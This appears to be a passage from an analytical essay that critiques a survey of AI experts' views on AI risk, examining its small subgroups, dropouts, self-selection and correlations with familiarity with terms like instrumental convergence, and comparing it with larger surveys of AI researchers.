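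Field says safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents. But averages of ten people's ratings would have only one decimal place, and the group's averages appear to be in sevenths. Seven is 9.3% of 75, so he may have calculated the share from about 75 people whose occupation he knew. Fourteen people could also produce averages in sevenths, but fourteen is 9.3% of 150, more than the whole sample.

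If there were seven, the averages limit what each of them can have answered:

| Statement | Total of the seven ratings | Least divided answers possible | Most divided answers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are overstated. | 11 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 |
| We can always turn AIs off. | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge. | 26 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

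None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. On self-preservation, they might have broadly agreed or been sharply divided. The small difference between their average rating and that of the academics is also very uncertain. If three of the seven had each chosen a rating one step lower, the group's average would have been 3.29, below that of the academics.

The seven safety researchers are too few to reveal factions within AI safety. They also can't explain much of Field's network. Suppose that everyone else had the same averages as the academics, that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2, and that answers to different statements were unrelated within each group. The seven would then produce a correlation of only about 0.10 between thinking that risks are overstated and thinking that we can always turn AIs off. A line in the network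 requires a correlation of at least 0.25, so most of the correlation behind any line between these two views would have to come from the other hundred or so respondents.

The network is therefore evidence about AI experts in general. The divisions people describe within AI safety are different, since Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform camps would probably both deny that we can always just turn AIs off.

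### What the readings can show

The readings included an emotional account of AI risk by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a mainstream media article, and an excerpt about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most agreeable. They were slightly more concerned about AI after reading, but the changes were too small for Field to tell whether the texts had caused them.

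Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

If a longer experiment confirmed that experts rarely change their minds, that would help rule out random answers and opinions made up on the spot. It wouldn't show that experts hold two worldviews, because a person in the middle of a continuum can ignore an article as easily as a person in a camp.

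The 24 people who left before the end also make the result harder to interpret. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question in its 2023 survey reached the last page. The organisation considered whether people had dropped out because they disliked questions about existential risk, and found too few dropouts to change its medians much. Field lost 22% of his respondents, so dropouts could have skewed his result much more. If the people most annoyed by a text about AI risk closed the page, the remaining readers would look more receptive than the full group.

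### Whether unfamiliarity makes experts sceptical

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical about AI safety more because they don't know its literature than because they disagree with its premises. Respondents who knew more about "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue certain goals, such as staying switched on, whatever else they are trying to achieve.

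The correlation between familiarity with the term and answers about risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. If all 111 respondents answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval is −0.40 to −0.05. A correlation this weak would not have been enough to link two statements in Field's network.

The results are less striking than the abstract's claim that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the main text, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well and 63% were unfamiliar with it, so the rest presumably knew a little about it. Many respondents seem to accept the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation.

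Field found a larger gap for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% (about four of 26) thought we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% (about 35 of 85) of those who knew it less well.

Some of this gap may reflect occupation. None of the seven safety researchers thought we can always turn AIs off. If they all knew the term, as one would expect, then without them the first figure would be four out of 19, or 21%. The gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 20, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. People who did and didn't know instrumental convergence well differed less on whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals (29% against 41% agreed), a difference of roughly three people among the 23 or so who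 knew the term well.

The causation could also run the other way. People who already worry that AI might escape human control have good reason to read about it, and they will come across these terms when they do. Grace and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates of them. Their sample was much larger, but that doesn't establish the direction of causation.

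Self-selection could produce the same correlation even if neither caused the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective. If experts like him also avoided Field's survey, it would be missing people who know the arguments and reject them.

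To see how much this matters, imagine a population in which half the experts know the literature, half are worried, and the two are unrelated. Informed sceptics reply half as often as everyone else. For every 100 people who would have replied at equal rates, the survey gets:

| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the literature | 25 | 12.5 |
| Doesn't know it | 25 | 25 |

Among respondents, knowing the literature now has a correlation of 0.17 with being worried, although the correlation in the population is zero. That is about three-quarters of 0.23. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. He hoped that separating academics, industry staff and safety researchers would reduce this bias, but informed sceptics could be missing from each group.

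Randomly assigning the readings avoids both reverse causation and self-selection into knowing the literature, so it is a better test of whether information changes minds. The results give little support to the familiarity explanation. Five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but if the test was too brief to show whether information would change worldviews, then the weak response isn't strong evidence that they are entrenched either.

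Sceptics can similarly attribute other people's worries to misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues asked 671 machine-learning researchers how far concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and almost 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's data offer some support for this view, because his more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts. Each side may know something the other doesn't, but these data don't show whether learning it would change either side's mind.

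### Later and larger surveys

Field put his questionnaire and more than 15 correlation plots online. Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis that sorts his respondents into groups, or a repeat of his survey with different people. The claim has become stronger in retelling. For example, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes the experts themselves as clustering into two groups. It also repeats the figure that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

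The "3%" in that headline comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that collected 4,260 usable responses in summer 2024. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at only 10.6%. These figures are consistent with the 78% in Field's survey who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, because a person can agree that a danger deserves attention while worrying more about something else.

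O'Donovan and colleagues also warn about explanations like Field's. Scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, but social research has found this explanation flawed. Field explains experts' scepticism in much the same way.

The nearest thing to the missing analysis of Field's respondents is a study by Bao and colleagues, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao's team sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits, using latent profile analysis, a close relative of latent-class analysis. They reported five profiles:

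| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Finding five profiles does not prove that the experts form five separate groups, and the "indifferent" profile contained only about five of the scientists. But the ambivalent profile is large enough to be a problem both for placing experts on a single line from optimism to pessimism and for dividing them into optimists and pessimists. Separate scales for risk and benefit could accommodate ambivalent experts without sorting anyone into camps.

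Grace and colleagues found a similar mixture in machine-learning researchers' forecasts for the long-run effects of human-level AI. About 64% gave a nonzero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48.4% saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.
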